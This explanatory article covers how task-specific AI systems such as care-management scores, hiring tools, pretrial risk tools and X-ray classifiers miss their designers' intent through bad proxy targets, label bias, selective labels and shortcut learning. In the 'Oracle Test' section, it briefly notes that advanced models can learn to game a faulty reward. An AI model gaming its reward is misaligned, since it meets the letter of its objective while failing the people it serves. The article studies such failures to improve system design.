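# How task-specific AI systems depart from their designers' intentions, and how their behaviour is specified and tested

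## What intended behaviour means for a system with one job

Hospitals, employers, banks, courts and welfare offices use task-specific AI systems, which each do one defined job. A system may estimate which patients will soon fall seriously ill, rank job applicants, or pick out benefit claims for investigation. Some are short statistical formulas, and others are large language models confined to a single task. Most serve as decision support, meaning that the system gives a score, an alert or a recommendation and a person or office decides. A common use is screening, which selects the members of a large group who will get further attention. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) reports that over 60% of the US population lives in places that use risk assessment tools in decisions about defendants awaiting trial.

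These systems often behave in ways their builders did not want. MIDAS, an algorithm Michigan used to detect fraud in unemployment benefits, falsely flagged more than 20,000 cases. One of the people accused, Brian Russell, had to file for bankruptcy, and the state cleared him two years later. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) opens with his case and argues that many AI products on the market do not work.

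A system has gone wrong if it departs from its intended behaviour, meaning what its designers wanted it to do under its conditions of use, whether or not they wrote that down. It can be unclear who counts as a designer, because many public bodies buy their systems from vendors, and buyer and vendor may want different things.

### From the goal to the outcome

In an invented hospital, patients die each year of infections that staff recognised too late. The managers' goal is to reduce these deaths. The hospital's records don't show which infections were recognised too late, so the developers choose a prediction target that the records do contain. A prediction target is the recorded quantity that a model is trained to predict, and here it is a diagnosis of serious infection that a doctor enters within the next 24 hours. The training data cover five years of admissions and include patients' ages,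 temperatures, blood results and whether the diagnosis followed. A learning algorithm searches these records for patterns and produces the model, a formula that turns a patient's current data into a score between 0 and 1, which estimates the probability that the diagnosis will follow.

The developers then set a threshold of 0.1, and any higher score sends an alert to a nurse's phone. The nurse may go to the patient at once, may finish the medication round first, or may have stopped reading the alerts weeks ago. A doctor may or may not start antibiotics. The outcome, whether the patient recovers or dies, comes only after these steps.

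In *Bridging Predictions and Interventions*, Raji, Liu and colleagues (2026) write the chain from prediction to decision in symbols. X is what is on record about a person, and Y is the outcome. The score, R(X) = E[Y | X], is the expected outcome for people with that record. Comparing the score with a threshold t gives an assessment Ŷ, equal to 1 if R(X) > t and to 0 otherwise, and the assessment informs a decision D. The score can affect the outcome only through that decision. If a nurse learns that a patient's risk is 80% and does nothing differently, the patient is no better off. In one large pilot study, randomly chosen caseworkers received a tool that suggested an employment programme for each jobseeker. Liu and colleagues report that the caseworkers largely ignored it, so even good suggestions can have helped very few people.

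In this simple form, Y is both what the model predicts and what the organisation wants to improve. In the invented hospital, these are different, because the model predicts diagnoses and the managers want fewer deaths.

### Ideal, design and revealed specification

Ortega, Maini and colleagues at the AI laboratory DeepMind proposed a vocabulary for such differences in 2018. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) defines the terms for policymakers. The ideal specification is a hypothetical description of the task that fully matches what the designers want. The design specification is what they build into the system. It is usually a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the one that matters. The revealed specification is the behaviour people observe once the system is in use.

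Ideally, the hospital would get an alert for every patient whose infection staff would otherwise recognise too late. The system is designed to send an alert for every patient whose record resembles those of past patients with the diagnosis. The hospital learns how the system actually behaves only after nurses have carried the phones for some months.

*Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) uses the word "misspecification" for the gap between the ideal specification and the design specification. Rudner and Toner illustrate it with Amazon's tool for rating job applicants from one to five stars. Amazon wanted high ratings for strong candidates, but its engineers trained the tool on the CVs of people the company had already hired. The tool therefore favoured candidates who resembled them and marked down CVs with phrases such as "women's chess club captain". The fault lay in the training objective,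 which the tool met.

A design can also miss the ideal less visibly if it ranks people by risk when the aim is to help those who would benefit most. If Y(0) is a person's outcome without an intervention and Y(1) is the outcome with it, a risk model ranks people by E[Y(0) | X]. A benefit model ranks them by E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X], which is harder to estimate because nobody observes both outcomes for the same person. Homelessness services in many parts of the US adopted a tool called VI-SPDAT, which assesses how likely a client is to become homeless again without further support. Ranking by risk may be what a service wants, since it protects the worst-off, but ranking by benefit works better if the aim is the greatest average improvement on a limited budget. Raji, Liu and colleagues object that organisations tend to make this choice by default when they adopt a ready-made tool.

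A gap between the design and revealed specifications appears when a model does well on the developers' data but behaves differently on hospital wards. Rudner and Toner list robustness, roughly a system's reliability under unfamiliar conditions, separately from specification. But when a system is in use, a lack of robustness appears as a difference between what the designers built for and what users see, so it fits the scheme well enough. The table shows where the main kinds of failure fit.

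| Kind of failure | What it could look like in the hospital | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Poor proxy as prediction target | Infections that no doctor recognised have no diagnosis on record, so the model learns to overlook them | Ideal to design |
| Shortcut: a pattern that predicts the target in the training data for reasons that do not hold in use | High scores follow from a blood test that doctors order only when they already suspect infection | Design to revealed |
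| Underspecification: many models do equally well on the test data but behave differently in use | Two versions with the same test results flag different patients on the maternity ward | Design to revealed |
| Distribution shift: a difference between the data used in training and the data met in use | The hospital opens a transplant unit, whose patients have unusual blood results | Design to revealed |
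| Feedback loop: the system's outputs change the data on which people later judge or retrain it | Alerts prompt early antibiotics, the infection never develops, and the record shows a false alarm | Design to revealed; after retraining, also ideal to design |
| Human reaction to the output | Nurses ignore sound alerts, or follow wrong ones against their own judgement | Design to revealed, if the staff count as part of the system |

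Feedback loops and human reactions are harder to fit into the scheme than the rest. Rudner and Toner explain it with a robot that has to carry a mug without breaking anything. The robot acts alone, and its behaviour is easy to separate from its surroundings. A hospital alert, however, affects patients only through the staff who respond to it. If developers count only the software as their system, they can report that it meets its specification even when no patient benefits.

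### Counting the errors

We can measure how far a system's behaviour is from the intended behaviour by counting how often the two differ. Suppose the hospital runs its system on 1,000 patients, 30 of whom have a serious infection.

| | Infection | No infection | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 18 | 97 | 115 |
| No alert | 12 | 873 | 885 |
| Total | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the infection whom the system flags, here 18 of 30, or 60%. Specificity is the share of patients without the infection whom it does not flag, here 873 of 970, or 90%. A nurse who receives an alert needs the positive predictive value, which is the share of flagged patients who have the infection. Here it is 18 of 115, or about 16%. Roughly five alerts in six are false, even though the system wrongly flags only one uninfected patient in ten.

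The cause is the base rate, the share of patients who have the condition. Uninfected patients outnumber infected ones by 32 to 1, so even a modest error rate among them produces most of the alerts. If 300 of the 1,000 patients had the infection, the same sensitivity and specificity would give 180 true alerts and 70 false ones, and the positive predictive value would be 72%. *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (2024) explains that sensitivity depends only on the positive cases and specificity only on the negative cases, so changing only the ratio between them affects neither measure. Overall accuracy is a poor guide when a condition is rare. The hospital's system is right about 891 patients in 1,000, while a system that never raised an alert would be right about 970.

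*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) works through a real case, the ADNEX model, which estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Of 894 women, 434 had a malignant tumour. With a threshold of 10%, ADNEX flagged 414 of these women and missed 20. It also flagged 164 of the 460 women with benign tumours, so its specificity was only 64%, far below that of the invented hospital. Even so, 72% of the women it flagged had cancer, because almost half of all 894 did.

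All these figures change with the threshold, but AUROC does not. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The hospital's 30 infected and 970 uninfected patients form 29,100 pairs, and with an AUROC of 0.85 the infected patient would have the higher score in 24,735 of them.

Since AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, it does not measure calibration, which is how closely estimated probabilities match what happens. In a well-calibrated system, about 20% of the patients with a score of 0.2 have the infection. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave its AUROC unchanged, but doctors following the model would then advise even a woman at extremely high risk against the more extensive operation. The problem was milder in their own data,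 where ADNEX had an AUROC of 0.91 but there were 23% more cancers than its probabilities implied. In their view, no value of AUROC is enough to call a model useful.

### Failure, accepted error and bad intention

The 97 false alerts in the example may not be a failure, because anyone who sets a threshold accepts some errors. Van Calster and colleagues explain that using a 10% threshold for ADNEX means accepting up to nine needless extensive operations for every cancer patient who correctly gets one, on the view that the benefit of the right operation is nine times the harm of a needless one. The hospital's false alerts outnumber its true ones by a little over five to one, and a needless nurse's visit does far less harm than needless surgery. If the designers expected about this many false alerts, the system is behaving as intended, even if the ward finds them annoying.

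That defence needs a figure that somebody settled beforehand. After the BBC uncovered cheating in English tests that foreign students took for UK visas, the Educational Testing Service used voice recognition to look for people who had sat the exam for others. It classed 58% of 58,459 tests as invalid. The Home Office, which lacked the expertise to check the results, began cancelling visas. Raji, Kumar and colleagues recount that opposing experts put the error rate anywhere from 1% to 30%. With estimates so far apart, it was hard to say whether a wrongly accused student was an expected error from a sound method or the result of a faulty one.

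A system can also do exactly what its designers wanted and cause harm because they wanted the wrong thing. Rudner and Toner mention both malicious and merely indifferent designers, and they call a close match between ideal and revealed specification necessary but not sufficient for a trustworthy system. From outside, a bad intention can be hard to tell from a malfunction. After Indiana automated its welfare decisions, denials of applications rose by 54%. This looks like a failure if the state wanted quicker and more accurate decisions, but the system worked if the state wanted fewer people on welfare. The two cases need different remedies, because better engineering helps a system that misses its aim but makes a system with a bad aim more effective.

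### Failures on record

Raji, Kumar and colleagues classified the ways in which AI systems fail to work, using cases from the AIAAIC repository, a collection of AI incidents and controversies that journalism professionals help compile. From over 800 cases, they kept 283, dated 2012 to 2021. They included a case if someone had presented the technology as AI, machine learning or data-driven, and if the reported harm came from a failure of the technology itself. They tagged each case with the element or cause of the failure, then repeatedly merged and regrouped the tags until they had four groups.

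Impossible tasks are jobs that no model could do. In 2020 researchers at Harrisburg University announced software to infer criminality from a person's face, an inference with no scientific basis. Engineering failures arise while developers design and build a system. Idaho wanted a formula to set Medicaid assistance limits for people with developmental and intellectual disabilities. Its developers had to throw out two-thirds of their records because of errors, and they built the formula from the rest.

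Some systems fail only after deployment, under conditions or uses that the designers did not plan for. In one year, the Las Vegas police ran almost half of their facial recognition searches on "non-suitable" images. Communication failures concern what sellers tell buyers. When the American Civil Liberties Union tested Amazon's facial recognition product, Rekognition, at its default setting, the product falsely matched 28 members of Congress to mugshots. Amazon replied that police should use a confidence threshold of 95% or 99%, but it had promoted the product with thresholds of 80% or 85% and put the advice to raise them in manuals that users did not read.

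The four groups only partly match the gaps between specifications. No design specification could approach the ideal for an impossible task. A communication failure may involve no gap on the vendor's side, if the product does what its engineers built it to do but the sales staff have promised something else. The 283 cases also cannot yield a failure rate, because a system that works without incident is unlikely to enter a repository of controversies.

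Raji, Kumar and colleagues began with failures because they could not find a satisfactory definition of "functionality". Fitness for the intended use is inadequate because some intended uses are impossible. Meeting the vendor's claims is also inadequate, because a product can meet undemanding specifications without solving the buyer's problem. Meeting the expectations of everyone concerned is too broad a test, since it includes every ethical objection to a system as well as the question of whether it works. The researchers insist that whether a system works is the first question to ask, and they fault research on AI alignment, among other fields, for assuming that developers can already get systems to carry out a clearly stated objective.

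The repository has grown since. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) counted 2,249 records in June 2026. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) surveys schemes that sort incidents by cause or by harm, and finds that nobody has applied any of them to the whole AI Incident Database, a similar collection. Causes are harder to establish than harms. News reports nearly always make clear what a system was for, but outsiders seldom learn exactly why it failed. *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (Pittaras and McGregor, 2022) therefore has annotators mark each label as "known" or "potential". In the first 41 incidents, just over half of the labels were "potential".

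## Predicting a stand-in for what matters

The invented hospital's model can fail patients even if it predicts recorded diagnoses very well. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes the outcome that decision-makers care about, Y*, from the recorded proxy, Y. X again stands for the inputs.

The model's score, E[Y | X], is then the sum of two parts:

E[Y | X] = E[Y* | X] + E[Y − Y* | X]

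The first part is what the designers want, and the second is the average difference between the record and the truth. A learning algorithm that receives only Y cannot separate them. If the difference is random, it averages out and does little harm. If it is systematically larger in one group, the algorithm carries it into that group's scores, and more data of the same kind will only reproduce it more precisely.

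Suppose doctors record nine in ten infections on the surgical ward but only six in ten on the geriatric ward, because older patients' symptoms are vaguer. Two patients, one on each ward, both have a 15% chance of infection. A well-trained model based on these records gives the surgical patient a score of 0.135 and the geriatric patient 0.09. With a threshold of 0.1, only the surgical patient gets an alert. The developers would not notice, because their test data have the same gaps as their training data. If both wards missed four infections in ten, all the scores would shrink by the same proportion, and lowering the threshold to 0.06 would correct the error.

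Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023), in *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, found this pattern in diabetes data from a US health survey whose participants take a blood test and report whether a doctor has ever diagnosed them. The researchers trained a model to predict the diagnosis from age, body mass index and race or ethnicity. Its scores were too low for every group when they counted anyone with a diagnosis or a positive blood test as having diabetes. The shortfall was largest for Black, Asian and Hispanic people, probably in part because they have less access to doctors. Including race and ethnicity as inputs did not fix this, because the error was in the target.

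### Medical costs in place of medical need

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines the best-known case of a bad target, a commercial algorithm that US health systems use to choose patients for care-management programmes. These programmes give people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this kind cover roughly 200 million people a year.

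The algorithm takes a year of a patient's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and costs but not race, and predicts the patient's total medical costs in the following year. At the hospital in the study, patients with scores above the 97th percentile were automatically considered for the programme. For those above the 55th percentile, the hospital sent information to the patient's doctor and asked whether the patient would benefit from the programme.

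The researchers had the algorithm's inputs and scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients, along with records of their later health. They compared Black and white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, anaemia and kidney failure than white patients with the same score, yet their costs were about the same. In the top 5% of scores, the following year's costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. Anyone who checked the algorithm only against cost, its own target, would have found it well calibrated for both groups.

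This is because less is spent on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, by an average of $1,801 a year among people with the same number of chronic illnesses. All of these patients had insurance, but poverty can still make it hard to get to a clinic or take time off work. Obermeyer and colleagues also point to lower trust in the health system and to how doctors treat Black patients. A Black patient therefore tends to be sicker than a white patient with the same expected costs, and forecasting costs more accurately would not change that. Machine-learning researchers call a recorded target a "label", and Obermeyer and colleagues call this kind of error "label choice bias".

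They state in their abstract that remedying the disparity would raise the share of Black patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. To get that figure, they ran a simulation in which they swapped white patients just above the 97th percentile with less healthy Black patients just below it, until patients at the margin were equally healthy. The swaps relied on illnesses recorded in the year that the algorithm was trying to predict. Those records would not exist when a model made its prediction, so 46.5% is a better measure of the disparity than of what a new target would achieve.

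A separate experiment gives a more practical estimate. The researchers trained three new models, which differed only in the target they predicted, on two-thirds of the data and tested them on the remaining third. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

| Prediction target | Their share of all costs | Their share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients among them |
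|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients. The three models differed much less in overall performance, and each predicted the other two's targets reasonably well. A developer who looked only at overall performance would have had no strong reason to reject cost as the target. Cost was also the customary choice. When the Society of Actuaries evaluated ten widely used algorithms, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted costs.

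The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients and confirmed the result. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When the manufacturer and the researchers replaced only the model's target, using an index of predicted health and predicted cost, the excess fell by 84% to 7,758.

The paper does not name the company, but *Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm*, Morse's news report for the healthcare industry, identifies it as Optum. Optum called the conclusions "misleading" because health systems choose patients on many grounds besides cost. The hospital's enrolment records can be used to partly check this reply. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who joined the programme. If the hospital had drawn the same number of people at random from each band of scores, the figure would have been 18.3%. The doctors'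 other considerations therefore hardly changed the share of Black patients at this hospital, though doctors elsewhere may do better.

### How extra inputs can make predictions worse

An organisation that has no better target can still choose the inputs. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, prove that including every available input can be the wrong choice when the target is a proxy. The usual advice to include everything is based on the theory that useful inputs will improve the model and the algorithm will disregard useless ones.

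Suppose that, among people with the same X, higher values of an additional input Z go with higher values of Y but lower values of Y*, or the reverse. Then a model without Z predicts Y* with lower mean squared error than a model with Z. The proof assumes that the prediction of the model with Z is linear in Z. The result also holds if Z is related to Y but, given X, has no linear association with Y*. If Y differs from Y* only by independent random noise, the usual advice is sound.

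The paper's example is a risk assessment for defendants. Judges care about future crime (Y*), but the data contain only future arrests (Y). The inputs are a person's past arrests (X) and how heavily the police patrol the person's neighbourhood (Z). Suppose neighbourhood has no effect on whether people commit crimes. If two people have equally long arrest records, the one from the more heavily policed area has probably committed fewer offences, because each offence there is more likely to end in an arrest. For the same reason, that person is likely to offend less in future than the other but to be arrested more.

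Zanger-Tishler and colleagues measure every quantity in standard deviations from the average. In their simulation, policing and behaviour each have an effect of 0.4 on arrests, and past and future behaviour have a correlation of 0.4. The figures below come from formulas in the appendix to an earlier version of their paper. They describe two people whose past arrests are both one standard deviation above average. Policing is one standard deviation above average in the first person's area and one below average in the second's.

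| | Heavily policed area | Lightly policed area |
|---|---|---|
| Expected future offending | 0.11 | 0.27 |
| Score based on past arrests | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Score based on past arrests and neighbourhood | 0.45 | −0.29 |

The fuller model puts the two people in the wrong order. Over the whole population, adding neighbourhood reduces the mean squared error for arrests from 0.95 to 0.84, which is the only change the developers would see, but increases the error for offending from 0.98 to 1.14. Giving everyone the average score of 0 would produce an error of 1.00, so the fuller model is worse for the judge's purpose than using no model.

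It is often impossible to check whether real data meet the condition, because nobody observes Y*. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues took 25,918 felony arrests from a large US county and simulated later offending under a range of assumptions. Leaving out location was better if people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to reoffend than people elsewhere of the same age and with the same number of past arrests. Including location was better if they were sufficiently more likely to reoffend. Researchers cannot tell from the arrest data which assumption is right.

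Health records contain a measure of illness as well as costs. The same researchers returned to the care-management problem, using a synthetic dataset that Obermeyer and colleagues had released to protect patients' privacy. They trained two models to predict future costs. One used 150 inputs, covering demographics, current health and past spending, and the other used only the 128 that described current health. They then counted how many of the patients each model selected had at least three chronic diseases in the following year. The smaller model found more of these patients at every programme size, and it also selected more Black patients. Because the researchers removed 22 inputs at once, the comparison does not show which of them made the larger model perform worse. Past spending is a plausible cause, because it predicts future spending better than it predicts illness.

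### Outcomes recorded only for some people

In the cases so far, everyone's outcome was recorded, even if the record was distorted. Often an organisation has no record of the outcome for people it treated in a certain way. A court learns whether a defendant is rearrested while awaiting trial only if a judge releases that defendant. A child welfare agency learns whether a child ends up in foster care only if it investigates the case. Researchers call such data selective labels.

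Suppose a hundred defendants come before a court with identical records. Fifty have relatives in the courtroom who promise to look after them, and the judge releases these fifty and detains the rest. Five of those released, or 10%, are rearrested. Of the fifty detained, 40% would have been rearrested if released, but the court has no way to observe this. A model trained on the court's data learns that people with this record have a 10% risk. If the court then relies on the score and releases all hundred, it should expect 25 rearrests instead of the 10 implied by the score. Testing the model on more of the court's past cases would not expose the mistake, because the outcomes for detained defendants are missing there too.

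Guerdan and colleagues place selective labels in a wider causal framework. They draw a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects, with past decisions standing between what decision-makers knew and what happened to people. From it they derive five ways in which a target can mislead, and all five can occur in the invented court:

- Outcome measurement error: an arrest is an imperfect sign of a crime.
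- Intervention effects: the judge's decision itself changes what the defendant goes on to do.
- Selective labels: detained defendants have no outcome on record.
- Selection bias: if the judge detains some kinds of people more often, the data contain too few of them.
- Confounding: the relatives' promise affected both the release and the outcome, but it is not in the data.

Of the five problems, only measurement error can arise when decisions don't affect the outcome, as when a model estimates the nutritional content of a meal. Guerdan and colleagues note that laboratory studies of how people work with AI often use tasks like that, whereas most real systems inform decisions meant to change the outcome. Good laboratory results may therefore not rule out the other four problems.

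The framework also separates two steps that developers usually merge. The first is a measurement model, a set of assumptions about how the available records relate to Y*. The second is the prediction model, which estimates the result of the first step from the inputs. Developers can test the prediction model on held-out data, but not the measurement model, because Y* is missing from those data too. Every system has a measurement model, even if its developers never wrote one down. For example, developers who use cost as the target without further thought in effect assume that cost equals need.

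### Past hiring decisions as the target

Amazon's recruiting tool predicted whether an applicant resembled the people Amazon had hired (Y), but what mattered was whether the applicant would do the job well (Y*). The tool marked down CVs that mentioned women's clubs. A perfect predictor of Y would have reproduced the recruiters' judgement, including any preference for men.

Reuters reported in 2018 that Amazon's engineers had made the tool neutral to particular gendered terms, but that this did not guarantee it would not discriminate in other ways. Amazon later disbanded the team. Deleting terms could not have fully solved the problem while the tool was still trained to predict past hiring, because anything else in a CV that correlated with being a man would still have helped the prediction. Leaving race out of the care-management algorithm had not prevented the racial disparity in its results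 either.

It is harder to say what Amazon should have predicted. Job performance sounds better, but a company observes it only for the people it hired, so the labels leave out everyone it rejected. Companies usually rely on supervisors' ratings to measure performance, and Obermeyer and colleagues point out that race and gender biases affect those too. Vendors of game-based hiring tests train their algorithms to favour applicants who resemble current employees, so they face the same difficulty.

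### Checking a target before use

Some checks need no data. Guerdan and colleagues recommend the "Oracle Test", a thought experiment devised by Chouldechova and others. Developers imagine a model that predicts the proxy perfectly and ask what would still worry them. In the case of the care-management algorithm, a perfect forecast of costs would still pass over sick people who get little treatment. The test works because it shows developers that a better model would not solve the problem. A better model is also no solution when advanced models learn to game a faulty reward.

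If an organisation has several plausible proxies, it can train a model on one and evaluate it on the others, a method Guerdan and colleagues call outcome cross-validation. The experiment with three targets suggests that developers should run this check separately for each group, since the overall results gave little warning. Where collecting the true outcome for a full training set would cost too much, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest collecting it for a small sample. The sample would be too small to train a model, but it could show which inputs to leave out.

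*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) presents a statistical warning sign called AEquity. It uses an autoencoder, a model that learns to compress and then reconstruct data. The researchers train it on growing samples from each group and measure how fast its errors fall. From this they estimate how much data a model would need to learn that group's patterns for a given target. If the estimates differ between Black and white patients classed as high-risk under the same target, the target may be picking out different kinds of people in each group.

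They tried AEquity on the care-management data with 1,024 patients, 3% of those available. With total costs as the target, the estimates for high-risk Black and white patients differed by 0.47 on a logarithmic scale, which means that one group would need about 1.4 times as much data as the other. With chronic conditions as the target, the difference was not statistically significant. The results therefore supported the target that Obermeyer and colleagues had preferred, using far fewer records.

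However, the answer to this test was already known, and some differences remained among low-risk patients whichever target the researchers used. Because AEquity compares groups with each other, it would miss a target that served its purpose equally badly for every group, and it could flag a sound target when the groups really do differ medically. The researchers accept that the method cannot pinpoint the cause of a bias. It can help people choose between candidate targets, but they still have to propose a good one.

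Adebamowo, Adebamowo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* that ethics committees and journals check privacy, consent and fairness but seldom ask whether a study's target still represents what it is supposed to represent. They offer ten prompts for reviewers and a template in which investigators justify their choices. Full review would apply only to studies that make certain claims, such as claims about fairness between groups or use in clinics. Their standard is stricter than the usual one in measurement theory because it requires both that a variable capture a concept and that the concept be the right one to pursue. For example, an insurer's cost variable may capture spending perfectly and still be a poor basis for allocating nursing care. The proposal rests on argument and published cases, so it is not yet clear how many bad targets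 the prompts would catch.

### Whether to decide by prediction at all

In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) dispute the assumption behind all these remedies, that a better target would make the system acceptable. Their term "predictive optimization" covers systems that use machine learning to predict individuals' futures and base decisions about them on the predictions, such as COMPAS, which estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. They reviewed 387 reports, articles and competition descriptions, found 47 such applications, and checked whether seven criticisms from the research literature applied to the eight most consequential.

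A mismatch between target and goal is one of the seven flaws. Others are that nobody can predict people's lives very accurately and that those affected have little chance to contest a decision. Wang and colleagues argue that these flaws make the systems fail by the vendors' own standards of accuracy, fairness and efficiency. Since the flaws recur and are hard to fix by technical means, the researchers would presume any such system illegitimate unless its developer can show how it avoids them. This presumption is broader than the evidence for it, which comes mainly from eight cases chosen for their high stakes.

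People rely on proxies too. A judge cannot see future crimes any more than a model can, and Amazon's tool learned its preferences from human recruiters. At the hospital in the care-management study, selecting the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions would have made the programme 29.2% Black, compared with 19.2% under the doctors' actual decisions. In a long line of research, statistical formulas have also predicted outcomes better than experts.

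That research supports the reply less than it seems to. Guerdan and colleagues point out that such comparisons usually score both people and models on the recorded label, Y, although people often have a broader goal. If a doctor enrols a very sick patient with low expected costs, a comparison based on cost data counts this as an error, even though it is a good decision given the patient's need. A fair comparison would have to measure Y*, the outcome that matters, so the choice of target is as important for judging the humans as for training the model.

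The reply is most convincing where a better target exists and someone is willing to use it. A vendor can reduce a disparity for millions of patients by changing one variable, while changing the habits of thousands of doctors is much harder. For pretrial detention, there is no good record of who commits crimes and the outcomes of detained people are missing, so the case for a presumption against prediction is stronger. The two sides have since worked together, and all four critics co-wrote the paper by Liu and colleagues on bridging prediction and intervention with Guerdan and Zanger-Tishler.

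## Learning the wrong pattern from the right data

Suppose the invented hospital fixes its records, so that the training data show every infection. The model can still learn a pattern its developers did not intend, such as relying on a blood test that doctors order only when they already suspect an infection. It will then do well on past records, but on the wards its alerts will come after a doctor already suspects the infection. A sepsis model used at many US hospitals relied on clinicians' suspicions in much the same way.

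### Why training favours shortcuts

A learning algorithm adjusts a model f to minimise the average of ℓ(f(X), Y) over the training examples, where ℓ is the penalty for predicting f(X) when the record shows Y. This average depends only on how closely the predictions match the records, so a rule that works because of the disease gets the same score as one that works because of the staff's habits if they predict equally well.

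*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on data like the training data but fail under different conditions. The researchers trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network classified new pictures of this kind easily, but it could only guess when the shapes were in other places, because it had learned the locations. Counting white pixels would also have worked on the training pictures, since the moons were smaller. Nothing in those pictures favoured shape, the rule people would expect the network to use, over location or pixel count. When a system learns to pursue a goal that merely coincided with the intended one in training, researchers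 call this goal misgeneralisation.

Developers usually test a model on held-out data, a randomly chosen part of their data that they keep out of training. This test exposes a model that has memorised its examples but not one that has learned a shortcut, because a random split leaves the same coincidences in both parts. Collecting more data in the same way doesn't remove these coincidences. If cows nearly always stand on grass, more photographs of cows will mostly show grass too. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that data alone rarely constrain a model enough and that developers have to build in assumptions. For example, a convolutional network, which is designed to detect the same patterns everywhere in an image, would not have learned the locations of the stars and moons.

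### Asthma and pneumonia

A well-known medical example comes from a large project in the mid-1990s that tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks were the most accurate models. On one dataset their AUROC was 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each input a single weight. The project also tried a method that produces readable if-then rules. According to one of these rules, patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia.

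Pneumonia patients with asthma really did die less often than pneumonia patients in general, because doctors usually sent them straight to intensive care. Suppose, using invented figures, that 5% of them die with this care and 25% would die at home, while the average for all pneumonia patients is 11%. A model trained on the hospital records will predict a 5% risk for asthma patients. That forecast is accurate as long as doctors keep sending them to intensive care. If a hospital uses it to decide whom to admit, it will send these patients home, where their risk is 25%.

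Past treatment changed the outcome, so the case also involves what Guerdan and colleagues call an intervention effect. Whether this makes the model wrong depends on its use. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, argues that the uncorrected model suits health insurers but needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment. An insurer wants to know what will happen to patients under the usual care.

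The project's researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the asthma pattern too. They could have corrected it, for instance by retraining without the asthma patients, but they worried that the networks might contain similar patterns that nobody could see. If pregnant women with pneumonia also received especially intensive treatment, a network might advise sending them home. The researchers chose logistic regression, which had learned the same pattern about asthma, because they could see the weight on asthma and change it.

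Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem with a more flexible model that people can still read:

g(E[Y | X]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(Xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(Xᵢ, Xⱼ)

The function g converts the probability of death to a scale on which the terms add up. Each fⱼ is a curve showing how one input, such as age, raises or lowers the risk, and each fᵢⱼ does the same for a pair of inputs. Doctors can view every term as a graph. On data from 14,199 patients the model had an AUROC of 0.857, slightly above logistic regression (0.843) and random forests (0.846), a method whose models are much harder to read. The graph for asthma again showed a reduced risk, and an expert could delete or redraw it.

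### Traces of the hospital in the X-ray

When a model works from X-rays, a doctor has no list of inputs to check. *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) describes neural networks trained to detect pneumonia, using 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and a network of hospitals in Indiana. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the images were labelled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. A network trained on images from Mount Sinai and the NIH had an AUROC of 0.931 on new images from those two places, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana.

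Even the 0.931 was misleading. The same network's AUROC was 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone. It did better on the mixture because, in most pairs of a patient with pneumonia and a patient without, the first came from Mount Sinai and the second from the NIH. Knowing the hospital was enough to rank such a pair correctly. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUROC of 0.861. A separate network identified the hospital in over 99.9% of these images. One clue was a metal token that technicians put in the corner of the image to mark left or right, but most regions of an image were each enough to identify the hospital.

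To test whether the unequal pneumonia rates were the cause, the researchers assembled five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each place. Every set had an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, and only the share of cases from each place varied.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | AUROC at these two places | AUROC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
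| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

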